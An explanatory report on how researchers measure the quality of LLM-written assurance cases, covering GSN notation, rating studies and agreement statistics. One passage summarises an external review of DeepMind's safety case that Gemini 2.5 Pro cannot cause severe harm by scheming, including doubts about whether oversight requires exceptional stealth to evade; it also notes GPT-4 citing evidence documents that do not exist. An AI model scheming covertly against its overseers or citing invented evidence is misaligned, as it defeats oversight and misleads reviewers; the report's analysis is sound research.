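# Measuring the quality of machine-generated assurance arguments

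## What an assurance argument is and what would make one good

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a property people depend on, such as safety, security or reliability. A case about safety is called a safety case. Companies write assurance cases for aircraft, railways, cars and medical devices, usually because whoever approves the system wants to see the reasoning as well as the test reports. Since 2023 researchers have also used large language models to write these arguments. To judge the results, they have asked experts for ratings, compared the output with a human-written case, checked its structure against rules, counted the doubts it covers, and had other models score it. These methods measure different things, and understanding what each one measures requires a clear picture of what an assurance argument is and how it can go wrong.

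The UK Ministry of Defence asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment (quoted in Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues, 2016, *Representation of Confidence in Assurance Cases Using the Beta Distribution*). The system's developer writes and reviews the case, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, requires a case from the makers of certain medical devices.

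The authority's reviewers have the harder job. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, point out that reviewers usually know much less about the system than its developers do, and may have to extract the argument from a long document before they can judge it. Some give up on the reasoning and comment on the presentation instead. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, mention that a case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to 400 other documents. A bad case can also do harm. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, cites the badly flawed case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, one of which exploded in mid-air, killing everyone on board.

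### Goals, strategies and solutions

Most studies of generated cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing arguments that began at the University of York in the early 1990s. *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association of safety engineers, contains the current rules. A goal, drawn as a rectangle, is a claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, describes how a claim breaks into smaller claims. A solution, drawn as a circle, refers to a piece of evidence. Authors can add context, assumptions (statements they deliberately leave unsupported) and justifications (reasons for a choice).

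Two kinds of link join these boxes. SupportedBy runs from a claim to whatever supports it, and InContextOf attaches the context, assumptions and justifications. The links must not form loops, so no goal can support itself. The same structure can also be written as indented text, known as structured prose, which suits language models better than diagrams do.

An author who draws SupportedBy links from goal G1 to goals G2 and G3 asserts that the truth of G2 and G3 is enough to establish G1. An author who links a goal to a solution asserts that the evidence is enough to establish the goal. These assertions may be wrong, and SCSC warns that using the notation "does not establish the truth of that argument".

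### An X-ray machine in nine elements

Duan and colleagues drew a deliberately tiny case for an airport X-ray backscatter machine. Sivakumar, Shan and colleagues later reproduced it in *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023) as a reference case, a human-written case to compare generated ones with.

The argument's top goal, G1, is that no cause of overradiation (a dose above the standard amount) remains. The strategy, S1, is to go through the identified causes. One branch, G2, covers the software, and its evidence is test results and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The other, G3, covers the timer interlock, a safeguard that stops the exposure when its time is up. Its evidence is another set of test results and a fault tree analysis, which works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it. The ninth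 element, C1, is the context, which is that someone has identified all the causes.

Duan and colleagues describe C1 as an assumption but draw it as context, although the notation has a separate element for assumptions and SCSC illustrates that element with nearly the same sentence. More seriously, C1 refers to the causes without listing them, so a reader has to infer from the two branches that there are two causes.

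Sivakumar and colleagues' prompt to GPT-4 is a fair example of how researchers ask a model for a case. It gives the model the role of assistant to a professional safety case developer. Pairs of questions and answers then explain what a safety case is, what format to use, which system the case covers and what it has to show. The prompt ends with an instruction to create a top-level case in GSN. In some runs the researchers added facts about the system, or the rules of the notation with an example. Researchers can also start from a pattern, a template distilled from earlier successful cases, with blanks for the details of the new system. Odu and colleagues wrote such patterns as logical rules and had two OpenAI models fill in the blanks.

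Three altered versions of the X-ray case are convenient for testing any measure of quality. They are illustrations written for this report and don't come from any published study.

| Element | Original | Reworded | Swapped | Gapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | All causes of overradiation have been eliminated | Nothing remains that could make the machine give too high a dose | Same | Same |
| C1 | Identified all causes of overradiation | The list of ways to an excessive dose leaves none out | Same | Same |
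| S1 | Argument over all identified causes | Take each listed way in turn | Same | Same |
| G2 | Software operating as intended | The control program does what its designers meant | Same | Same |
| Sn1 | Formal verification results | Proof that the program meets its specification | Moves under G3 | Same |
| Sn2 | Testing results | Records of trials | Moves under G3 | Same |
| G3 | Timer interlock operating correctly | The exposure cut-off clock works properly | Same | Absent |
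| Sn3 | Fault tree analysis | Study of how component failures could combine | Moves under G2 | Absent |
| Sn4 | Testing results | Records of trials | Moves under G2 | Absent |

The Reworded version keeps every inference and piece of evidence from the original argument but shares none of its content words. A good measure of reasoning should give both versions the same score.

Swapped does the reverse by keeping every word but putting the two software documents under the timer goal and the two timer documents under the software goal. Sn2 and Sn4 both read "Testing results", so a reader can't see that those two have been exchanged. The variant is defined by the documents' contents rather than their titles, because an engineer could in principle prove a timer correct or draw a fault tree for software. The proof in Sn1 is still about the program, even under the timer goal.

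Gapped omits the timer branch and keeps six elements. Its argument about the software is as good as before. S1 still describes an argument over all identified causes, but C1 never lists them, so a reader who has not seen the original cannot tell that one is missing.

### Six qualities that a score might be about

Work on how to evaluate human-written assurance cases began well before language models. Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, worked out what a reviewer has to establish at each step of an argument. *Criteria to Systematically Evaluate (Safety) Assurance Cases* (Chowdhury, Wassyng and colleagues, 2019) sets out criteria for a case's structure and content. *Assurance Case Templates* (Chowdhury, 2021) gives a fuller version, with five criteria for structure (syntax, traceability, robustness to change, understandability and efficiency) and seven for content (a convincing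 basis, rigour, the quality of the hazard analysis, completeness, the handling of repeated arguments, the reduction of risk to as low as reasonably practicable, and confidence). Only the hazard and risk-reduction criteria are specific to safety.

Confidence is one entry on that list, and Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that it can't be reduced to a single attribute. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they divide it into logical soundness, probability, examination by challenge and reply, and the remaining risks. For judging generated cases, it is enough to distinguish six qualities, and a case can do well on one and badly on another.

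**Well-formedness** means obeying the notation's rules on elements and links. Swapped and Gapped both pass, since the rules allow any solution to support any goal and allow a goal to have only one supporting goal. Chowdhury values a syntax check partly because errors suggest a careless author. That inference is reasonable for people but less reliable for a language model, which can produce correct notation even when the argument is empty.

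**Faithfulness to the system** means that the case describes the real machine and cites documents that exist. A solution is only a reference, so a model can write "Formal verification results" whether or not anyone verified anything. Sivakumar and colleagues name such invention as a risk in their own method. The nearest published criterion is Chowdhury's traceability, which calls for a cross-reference from each piece of evidence to an item in the system's development. A measure based only on the text of a case cannot check the documents it cites. Duan and colleagues made up the X-ray case as an illustration, with no named machine or test reports behind it, so studies that use it can measure closeness to a reference case but not faithfulness to a system.

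**Valid inference** concerns the steps from claims to claims, which Rushby calls reasoning steps and keeps apart from evidential steps, where evidence supports a claim directly. The usual view is that no assurance case proves its conclusion, so its steps need only be inductive: the smaller claims suggest the larger one without guaranteeing it. Rushby wants reasoning steps to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true the larger one must be. In the X-ray case the inductive reading is

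G2 AND G3 SUGGESTS G1

and for this to be any good at all, there must be some missing premise *a* that would turn it into

*a* AND G2 AND G3 IMPLIES G1.

An inductive reasoning step needs a further premise for its conclusion to follow deductively. If no such premise is conceivable, the step is a fallacy. If the author knows what the premise is, it belongs in the argument, and adding it is an easy repair. If the author has no idea what it is, nobody can estimate how much doubt its absence leaves.

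In the X-ray case, the repair requires *a* to say two things. The first is that software faults and timer failures are the only causes of overradiation, which C1 more or less covers. The second is that software "operating as intended" never delivers too high a dose. Nothing in the case covers this, and what was intended could be wrong. Rushby notes that investigators have traced some aircraft incidents to faulty requirements for systems implemented in software. By this test, the human-written original is incomplete. Gapped is much worse, because its *a* would have to say that software is the only cause, which is false of a machine that also relies on a timer. Swapped doesn't change the reasoning step.

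The deductive standard faces a serious objection from the philosophy of science. A metal bar lengthens in proportion to its temperature, unless something rigid encases it, someone is hammering one end flat, or any of endless other exceptions applies. If no one can list every exception for a metal bar, no one can do it for an X-ray machine, so honesty would seem to require that all reasoning steps be inductive. Rushby grants that the deductive claim is a kind of hubris but thinks it is justified, because reviewers then know exactly what the author is standing behind and have something definite to attack. Other researchers would rather calculate probabilities through the whole argument. Rushby objects that this ignores what the intermediate claims say, and so amounts to discarding them and keeping only the evidence. The 2015 report leaves open whether anyone can build a full-size case with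 only deductive reasoning steps. Still, "do these claims really imply that one?" is about as clear a question as a reviewer can ask about a generated case.

**Sufficient evidence**, taken together, makes a claim probable enough for a reviewer to count it as settled. This is a stronger requirement than support: on the standard Bayesian account, evidence E supports a claim H when learning E makes H more probable, that is, when P(H | E) > P(H). For the software goal, the evidence is sufficient if P(G2 | Sn1 AND Sn2) is high enough. Swapped fails here because its evidence for G2 is Sn3 and Sn4, which are documents about a timer. They contain almost no information about the software, so P(G2 | Sn3 AND Sn4) should hardly differ from P(G2).

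Rushby calls an argument sound when its logic is valid and every evidential step crosses a threshold, which can be lower for systems that pose less risk. Chowdhury is warier of numbers because the choice of starting probabilities is subjective. The title of a piece of evidence doesn't support a claim by itself. For example, "Testing results" might refer to a test that the system failed.

**Completeness against doubts** concerns what the author has left out. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence, and Rushby recommends that reviewers propose plausible defeaters for each step of the argument and check that the step survives them. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support rather than trouble, which is especially common in people assessing a case they wrote themselves. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017)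 makes the stronger demand that the argument be indefeasible, meaning that no new information would overturn it.

Such doubts tend to be about the word "all". Chowdhury distinguishes three kinds of claim: those about a set that nobody can list in full, such as every hazard; those about a known set that is too big to check, such as every combination of inputs; and those that someone can check item by item. C1 is of the first kind. At best, an author can record how the search for causes went and answer the objections to it, and the X-ray case does neither.

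Leaving out a weak branch of an argument can raise the proportion of doubts eliminated. In Duan and colleagues' sample figures for the X-ray case, reviewers have eliminated 11 of the 13 doubts they raised about the software branch and 5 of the 17 about the timer, or 16 of 30 overall. Gapped has no timer branch, so on the same figures it would score 11 out of 13, or 85% instead of 53%. The method keeps both numbers and gives credit for a longer list of doubts, so 8 out of 10 counts for more than 4 out of 5, but this safeguard is lost if only the percentage is reported.

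**Usefulness to the decision-maker** depends on who is deciding what. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate the confidence that a decision requires from the confidence that the argument provides. The required confidence is not a property of the text. A draft with obvious gaps may be useful to a developer who will fill them but useless to a regulator.

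A good argument is also readable. Chowdhury would let reviewers refuse to evaluate a case whose layout makes it unintelligible, and gives an example of two layouts with the same reasoning. One has a separate branch for every hazard, while the other has a single claim that the developers have dealt with all of them and a reference to a document that explains how. The second is quicker to review, but a measure based on counting boxes or comparing diagrams would show a large difference between the two. A shorter case isn't necessarily better, though. Gapped is the shortest of the four versions of the X-ray case and the easiest to follow, but an official who relied on it would approve the machine without learning that its safety also depends on a timer.

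## How experts rate generated arguments

The most direct way to judge a generated assurance case is to ask assurance-case experts to rate it. Researchers have to decide what the raters see, what scale they use, whether to tell them that a model wrote the case, and how to handle disagreement. The GPT-4 study by Sivakumar and colleagues is small enough to follow from the prompt to the final average rating.

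### From the prompt to the average

The researchers used two reference cases, the X-ray case and a 14-element case for a machine-learning component that classifies the road surface from tyre noise so that a car can adjust its controls and keep its grip. They wrote four prompts for each system, one for each combination of including or omitting facts about the system and including or omitting the rules of GSN with an example. GPT-4 can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they ran each prompt four times, which produced 16 cases per system and 32 in total.

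GPT-4 wrote its cases as structured prose, and the researchers redrew each one as a diagram for the raters. This may have hidden some mistakes. In a preliminary quiz on GSN notation, GPT-4 had described assumptions as text in angled brackets, when they are drawn as ellipses. A person redrawing a case by hand would correct that error without thinking.

Two graduate students and a faculty member rated the diagrams. Each case received one score for similarity to the reference case and another for reasonability, a measure that Sivakumar and colleagues took from an earlier study of a different kind of diagram. Both scales run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The similarity labels go from "totally correct" to "incorrect", which is odd for a measure of resemblance, because a rater who followed them would have to mark down a sound argument for reasoning differently from the reference.

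The paper doesn't mention hiding the cases' origin from the raters, which would have been difficult since GPT-4 wrote all 32. Knowing the origin could have made the raters harsher or more lenient. A bigger problem is that they scored no human-written cases in the same way, so it is hard to say how bad the X-ray case's 3 for similarity is. Two engineers who start from the same description will write different cases, and a second engineer's attempt at the X-ray case might also have scored 3.

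When the raters disagreed, they met to resolve it. The averages over the four runs were as follows.

| Prompt included | Similarity, tyre noise | Similarity, X-ray | Reasonability, tyre noise | Reasonability, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither facts nor GSN rules | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| Facts about the system | 2.8 | 3 | 2.75 | 2 |
| GSN rules and an example | 3.25 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Both | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
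| Average | 3 | 3.38 | 2.69 | 2.31 |

The averages for the individual prompts are all multiples of 0.25, except the 2.8, which is presumably 2.75 rounded. This pattern would result if the raters agreed on one whole-number score for each case. A difference of 0.25 between two prompts would then mean that one case in four scored one point better. Agreed scores also hide how much the raters differed before they met, and a student may defer to a professor. Sivakumar and colleagues calculated an agreement statistic for the quiz but not for these ratings.

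Adding facts about the system to the prompt raised the tyre-noise cases' rated similarity to the reference by about 0.75, whether or not the prompt also included the GSN rules. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024), the master's thesis that grew out of this work, prints the X-ray prompt with facts but without the rules. That prompt gives GPT-4 all four solutions from the reference case, already sorted by goal. Even so, the resulting cases averaged only 3, and 3.5 when the prompt also included the rules. GPT-4 may have buried these solutions among elements of its own, or the raters may have been strict about layout, but one number per case isn't enough to tell.

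Sivakumar and colleagues round the average ratings to the nearest label, which makes the cases moderately correct for both systems, moderately reasonable for tyre noise and mostly reasonable for the X-ray machine. The difference between "moderately" and "mostly" reasonable is about six points in total across 16 cases. They conclude that people still have to be involved, which is fair given scores in the middle of the scale. They also estimate that GPT-4's cases are at best about 80 to 90 percent structurally and semantically correct. That figure can't come from the raters, and seems to come from the study's cosine similarity scores of 0.87 and 0.89, which a program computed from the text.

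The thesis adds a third and larger reference case, for a system that helps a driver stay in lane. Sivakumar replaced the human ratings of similarity with automatic scores, so people rated only the reasonability of the generated cases. The lane system's average ratings for the four prompts are 2.7, 2.4, 2.8 and 1.9. The thesis gives the overall average as 2, but the mean of those four numbers is 2.45. The verdict of "mostly reasonable" still holds, because 2.45 also rounds to 2. However, the printed figure makes the lane cases look like the most reasonable of the three sets, when the X-ray cases were actually the most reasonable. The thesis also gives the number of assessors as two in one place and three in another.

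### What counts as reasonable

An element is reasonable if it "could reasonably be in the ground-truth but is not", where the ground truth is the reference case. This measure is sensible because reference cases leave things out, as the X-ray case does, and a rater who looked only for resemblance would penalise a model for adding something useful.

In one run for the X-ray machine, GPT-4 had the GSN rules but no facts about the system. It added a goal about compliance with all relevant safety standards and regulations. Two smaller claims supported this goal, one that the machine's design follows the standards and the other that operating procedures follow the regulations. The evidence was "Compliance certification documents" and "Training records and operation manuals". Sivakumar and colleagues cite this branch as an example of valid elements that are absent from the reference. The four X-ray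 cases from that prompt averaged 2.25 for reasonability.

Nothing in GPT-4's input indicated that such documents existed, and they don't, because the machine is invented. By the definition, the raters were still probably right, because a case for an X-ray machine could well cite certificates, and the definition requires nothing more. A rater can answer from general knowledge of X-ray machines without looking for any documents. Graydon and Lehman (2025) surveyed 14 works for NASA in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* and reminded readers that "Evidence is Not an Artifact". A certificate is an artifact, and it becomes evidence only if its contents give someone a reason to believe the claim.

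Even if the documents existed, an operation manual would only describe procedures, and a training record would only show who had received instruction. Somebody would still have to compare the procedures with the regulations to show that they align. The certificates may also make the argument circular, because an authority often reads a safety case to decide whether to certify the machine. The resulting certificate can't be part of that case, though an earlier certificate for a component could be. Compliance with the standards also doesn't rule out every cause of overradiation unless the standards deal with all of them.

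The branch is also generic enough to fit a lift or an infusion pump unchanged. A model could score well for reasonability by adding branches on compliance, training and maintenance to every case, without using any information about the system.

The definition applies only to elements that the reference lacks, so it largely misses omissions and misplaced evidence. Gapped, the version of the X-ray case without the timer branch, adds no elements, so it contains nothing unreasonable under the definition. The same is true of Swapped, which uses only elements from the reference but puts the evidence under the wrong goals. Similarity ratings should reflect both flaws better because raters can see the reference diagram, but it's unclear how much they should deduct. Everything in Gapped matches the reference word for word, but a whole safeguard is missing, so a rater could defend either "mostly correct"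 or "slightly correct".

Unlike a program that compares words, human raters can recognise that Reworded makes the same argument as the original.

Reasonability makes more sense as a rating of a drafting aid. Sivakumar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 can propose relevant elements that the author of a case has not thought of, and a developer who reads "Compliance certification documents" may well check whether any exist. The branch would be a useful suggestion if it carried GSN's mark for an element that still needs replacing with something concrete, but without that mark a reader will assume that the documents are on file.

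### Scoring each claim and each document

A single score for a whole diagram doesn't show which part to fix. *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the self-driving car company Waymo, has assessors give each claim two scores. One is for procedural support, meaning the company has specified a process, and the other is for implementation support, meaning it can show that people applied the process. The assessors judge the status of each piece of evidence separately.

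For the claim that the X-ray machine's timer works, procedural support might be a plan for testing the timer, and implementation support might be the records of those tests. A company with an excellent plan and no records would score well on procedural support and badly on implementation support. A single score would fall in the middle and hide the lack of records. The original X-ray case has three goals and four pieces of evidence, so assessors would record ten judgments about it.

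GPT-4's compliance branch would do badly under this scheme. Assessors would want to see a process for checking the operating procedures against the regulations and a record that someone had carried out the check. The manuals and training records are neither, and the certificates do not exist.

Bottom-up scoring can miss claims that a case omits, because it starts from the claims already there. An assessor scoring Gapped this way would have no row for the timer. Schnelle and colleagues say that their method is not conclusive by itself, and Waymo's wider framework also includes a top-down assessment of the argument.

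The method also requires access to the company's records. Assessors have that access in the method's main use, which is internal decisions about what to improve. Outsiders may instead see only the company's processes. Waymo (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, audited Waymo's processes for managing and assessing its safety case programme. Such an audit can show that a company follows a credible process, but the resulting argument may still be bad. Researchers who want to score generated cases this way would need a real product and permission to read its files.

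### Six people and one case

A full review takes much longer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and the non-profit SaferAI. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months. At that rate, reviewing 32 cases would take one person more than ten years. Sivakumar and colleagues' cases were far smaller, but the time a full review takes helps explain why nobody compares prompts this way.

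DeepMind's case concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The argument has two branches. One says that a model would need both exceptional stealth, at the level of the most skilled humans, and some situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, to cause severe harm by scheming:

SEVERE HARM IMPLIES (STEALTH AND AWARENESS).

The other branch uses test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two:

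NOT STEALTH OR NOT AWARENESS.

If both statements are true, the model can't cause severe harm by scheming. The inference is deductively valid, so whether the argument is sound depends on whether the statements are true and what their terms mean.

After background reading, each reviewer read the case alone and wrote down concerns. The team then examined the case's scope and purpose, checked its structure and logic, and built their own model of the system. They brainstormed ways the model could cause harm and worked out four in detail. Some members then weighed the evidence while others looked for counter-examples to the theory behind the argument. Finally, the team developed three counter-cases, which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. DeepMind clarified the intent of the top-level claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

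The team praised the case's clear top-level claim, its presentation of the argument and its thoughtful tests, and considered it unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models. A rater who spent half an hour on the case and scored it on a five-point scale would probably have given it a good score.

The reviewers first ran into unclear definitions. DeepMind's paper does not define "severe harm", so they had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The case covers "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether that meant some teams at DeepMind or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether "the model" included the tools and memory that people connect to it, or whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy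 Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The reviewers found a more serious problem under the first branch. One premise there is that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. DeepMind labels the evidence for this premise "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging or taking over a company. They call this an intuitive analogy. The label has the same fault as "Compliance certification documents", though GPT-4 did not write this one. A rater who asks only whether a kind of evidence is appropriate will accept both labels.

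The reviewers then looked for cases in which people had caused great harm without stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The review puts the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The second example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because $460 million is less than half their own financial threshold for severe harm. Both were also accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its premise is about deliberate sabotage. But the CrowdStrike example is enough to put that premise in doubt, because if a careless change can get past ordinary controls and do that much damage, it is hard to see why a deliberate one would need exceptional stealth.

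Finding the CrowdStrike example required knowledge from outside the case and time to search. Even a careful comparison of a diagram with a reference would not have turned it up. But a review like this doesn't produce a score for ranking two models. No second team reviewed the same case independently, so we can't know which problems another six people would have found or missed. Some of the concerns are requests for information, and DeepMind may have documents that answer them.

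Two of the reviewers also tried to quantify the strength of the evidence by estimating how much more likely the test results would be if a claim were true than if it were false. They found the numbers of little direct use, but the exercise helped because it forced them to look at the evidence from different angles.

### The "worse" safety report

Robin Bloomfield, who with Rushby developed the review method that the DeepMind team used, has a similar view of writing assurance cases. In a talk to other assurance specialists, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, 2025), he asked why he had preferred the "worse" of two safety reports. The slides don't state the answer, but they suggest that the "worse" report did more to show that its writers understood their system. Bloomfield cites a principle from British nuclear regulation that treats a safety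 case as a way of showing understanding.

He distinguishes between people who produce a good case because they struggled with it and people who produce one despite the struggle. A tool that removes the struggle is a clear improvement if the struggle is only an obstacle. But if engineers learn what could go wrong by struggling, the same tool could give them a better document and leave them knowing less about the machine.

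As language models get better at writing assurance cases, a high rating for the text becomes weaker evidence that its authors understand their system. Suppose that when people write every word themselves, the probability of a good text is 0.6 if they understand the system and 0.1 if they don't. A good text then multiplies the odds that they understand it by six. If everyone has a capable language model, suppose those probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.8. The texts are better on average, but a good one multiplies the odds by only about 1.1. These numbers are invented, but the direction of the change is hard to avoid.

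A rubric could recover some of this by rewarding specific details. Bloomfield lists assumptions, limitations and sensitivities among what a model of a system should record. An author who explains how this timer could fail has shown more than one who promises compliance with all relevant standards, so GPT-4's generic branch would lose marks. But a language model with access to the design documents can write specific details too, so a stricter rubric only postpones the problem.

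Questioning the engineers would be more informative. A reviewer could take the document away and ask them which piece of evidence they would least like to lose, or hand them Swapped and see whether they notice that the proof about the software is now under the timer. Graydon and Lehman want experiments on this human side. They argue that the thinking is the hard part of an assurance case and that nobody can automate it. They also point out that supervising a model's output is a different task from writing, and that we don't know how well people do it.

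Bloomfield is more hopeful. When he had two models propose doubts about a real project, he found that the dialogue could support understanding and that the models' different assumptions about scope were informative. He also noted that the dialogue could displace thinking and was "somewhat addictive". An experiment could settle some of this by having one group of engineers write a case by hand and another edit a generated one, then asking both groups to answer questions about the system without the document.

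## How far expert raters agree

The three raters in the GPT-4 study met to settle their differences, so its published scores don't show how much a rating depends on who gives it. Measuring that requires at least two people to score the same cases separately. Researchers can then summarise inter-rater agreement, or how far the raters' judgments match, in a single number. Studies of generated cases have used Kendall's tau for this, while Cohen's kappa is a common choice when people sort items into categories. Tau compares how raters order the cases, so two raters can have a perfect tau without ever giving the same score.

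### The same order or the same score

Kendall's tau is about order. For every pair of cases, check which one each rater scored higher. The pair is concordant if the raters agree and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant pairs, D discordant pairs and no ties,

tau = (C − D) / (C + D).

Tau is 1 when both raters put the cases in the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

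Cohen's kappa is about the scores themselves. Let P be the proportion of cases that get the same score from both raters, and E the proportion that would match by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Then

kappa = (P − E) / (1 − E),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose one rater gives four cases the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. All six pairs of cases are concordant, so tau is 1. The raters never give the same case the same score, so P is 0. Both use each of the scores 2, 3 and 4 a quarter of the time, so E = 3 × (1/4 × 1/4) = 0.1875, and kappa is −0.1875/0.8125, or about −0.23. A weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, would be 0.33 if the credit falls linearly with the difference between the scores.

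These two raters would always agree about which of two models wrote the better case, but they would disagree about how many cases are good enough. If 1 is the best score and the cut-off is 2, one rater passes two cases and the other passes one.

Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. Suppose two reviewers decide whether each of 100 links between evidence and claims is acceptable. They both accept 85 and both reject 5. They disagree on the other 10, and each reviewer accepts five of those. They agree on 90% of the links, but each accepts 90 links, so E = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is only 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. If they had both accepted 45 links and both rejected 45, with the same split on the other 10, E would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.8.

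The lower figure is a reason for caution if the review is meant to find bad links. The two reviewers rejected 15 links between them, but both rejected only 5 of those. The 90% agreement comes mostly from links that neither reviewer rejected.

### What the published figures measure

In the study by Odu and colleagues, two of the authors independently rated the reasonability of 40 generated cases from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Tau between their ratings was 0.69, and the paper concludes that the ratings were "consistent, reliable and similar". Tau can't show that ratings are similar, because it ignores whether one rater is harsher than the other. The two raters' averages for the four systems, with ten cases each, show a difference in harshness.

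| System | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| BlueROV2 (underwater robot) | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| IM Software | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| GPCA (drug infusion pump) | 3.7 | 3.1 |
| All 40 cases | 3.13 | 2.68 |

Rater 1 was harsher by 0.45 points on average, which is more than the 0.30-point difference between the two models in the study. GPT-4o's cases averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo's 3.05, where lower is better. The comparison between models still holds because both raters scored every case and each gave GPT-4o the better average. But if rater 1 had scored only GPT-4o's cases and rater 2 only GPT-4 Turbo's, the averages would have been 3.0 and 2.85, and GPT-4 Turbo would have looked better.

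The averages also limit how often the raters can have given the same score. Broken down by model and system, the averages show that the raters' scores differed by a total of at least 20 points over the 40 cases. If the raters never differed by more than one point on a case, they gave different scores in at least half of the cases.

Even the agreement about order may depend heavily on the choice of systems. Both raters' averages put the systems in the same order, and 600 of the 780 pairs among the 40 cases compare cases about different systems. Without ties, two raters who agreed completely about the order of the systems but ranked the ten cases within each system at random would have an average tau of about 0.77. So a tau of 0.69 doesn't establish that the raters could agree on which of two infusion pump cases was better. A separate tau for each system would help show whether they could.

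Sivakumar and colleagues report a tau of 0.73, but only for the preliminary quiz on GSN. Two graduate students independently scored GPT-4's answers to 19 questions from 1 (completely accurate) to 5, in four rounds with taus of 0.66, 0.86, 0.63 and 0.77. Marking a quiz is easier than judging an argument, because the answers to questions such as whether an element can have several children are in the GSN standard.

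The quiz scores also contain many ties, because most answers got a 1. In the first round one student's average was 1.16, so at most three of the 19 answers can have got anything worse than a 1. At least 123 of the 171 pairs were therefore tied. The formula that Sivakumar and colleagues print is the one above, which leaves tied pairs out altogether. A version called tau-b counts some of them against the raters:

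tau-b = (C − D) / √(U × V),

where U is the number of pairs to which one rater gives different scores, and V is the same number for the other rater.

The choice of formula can change the result substantially. In an invented example, each student rates 15 answers as 1 and the other four as 3, but only two answers get a 3 from both. Each student's average is then 1.42, close to the real averages of 1.48 and 1.40. There are 26 concordant pairs and 4 discordant ones, so the printed formula gives 22/30, or 0.73. Since U and V are both 60, tau-b is 22/60, or 0.37, and kappa is also 0.37. Sivakumar and colleagues used an online calculator that may have handled ties differently from their formula, but a reader can't tell from 0.73 alone whether the students agreed about which answers were bad.

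### Two reviewers and 45 fallacies

Two people can also give an argument the same score for different reasons. For *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006), two of its authors independently read three real safety cases and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty. The cases covered reducing the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe, storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay, and managing all of European airspace. The two reviewers then discussed their findings and agreed on a combined list.

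| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined list | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 15 | 18 | 29 | 4 |
| Waste repository | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 | 4 |

The two reviewers' combined lists contain 45 fallacies, only 8 of which both reviewers found independently. Yet their counts rank the three cases in the same order, so tau is 1, and both considered the repository case the most compelling. Three cases are too few for this tau to mean much, but the example shows that people can agree about which argument is worst while disagreeing about what is wrong with it.

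Greenwell and colleagues wanted a fuller list of fallacies and weren't trying to measure consistency, but they do explain some of the differences. The aircraft separation case repeats one bad inference many times. Reviewer A flagged the first few instances and ignored the rest, while B flagged them all. This doesn't explain the low overlap, because if the repeated inference counted once, the reviewers would still share only one or two of the 15 entries in the combined list. A also had more training in logic and found a wider variety of fallacies. Each reviewer flagged two passages in that case for misleading or ambiguous language, with none in common.

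Both reviewers noticed a serious gap in the European airspace case. Its arguments treat each region separately and leave out the handover of aircraft from a controller in one region to a controller in the next.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many fallacies both reviewers missed. In the airspace case, B found 4 of A's 10 fallacies, or 40%. If the 8 fallacies B found were also 40% of all those in the case, there were about 20, which is six more than the two reviewers found between them. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The estimate depends on every fallacy being equally easy to find. If some are obvious and others subtle, the true number is probably higher.

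### Disagreeing with oneself

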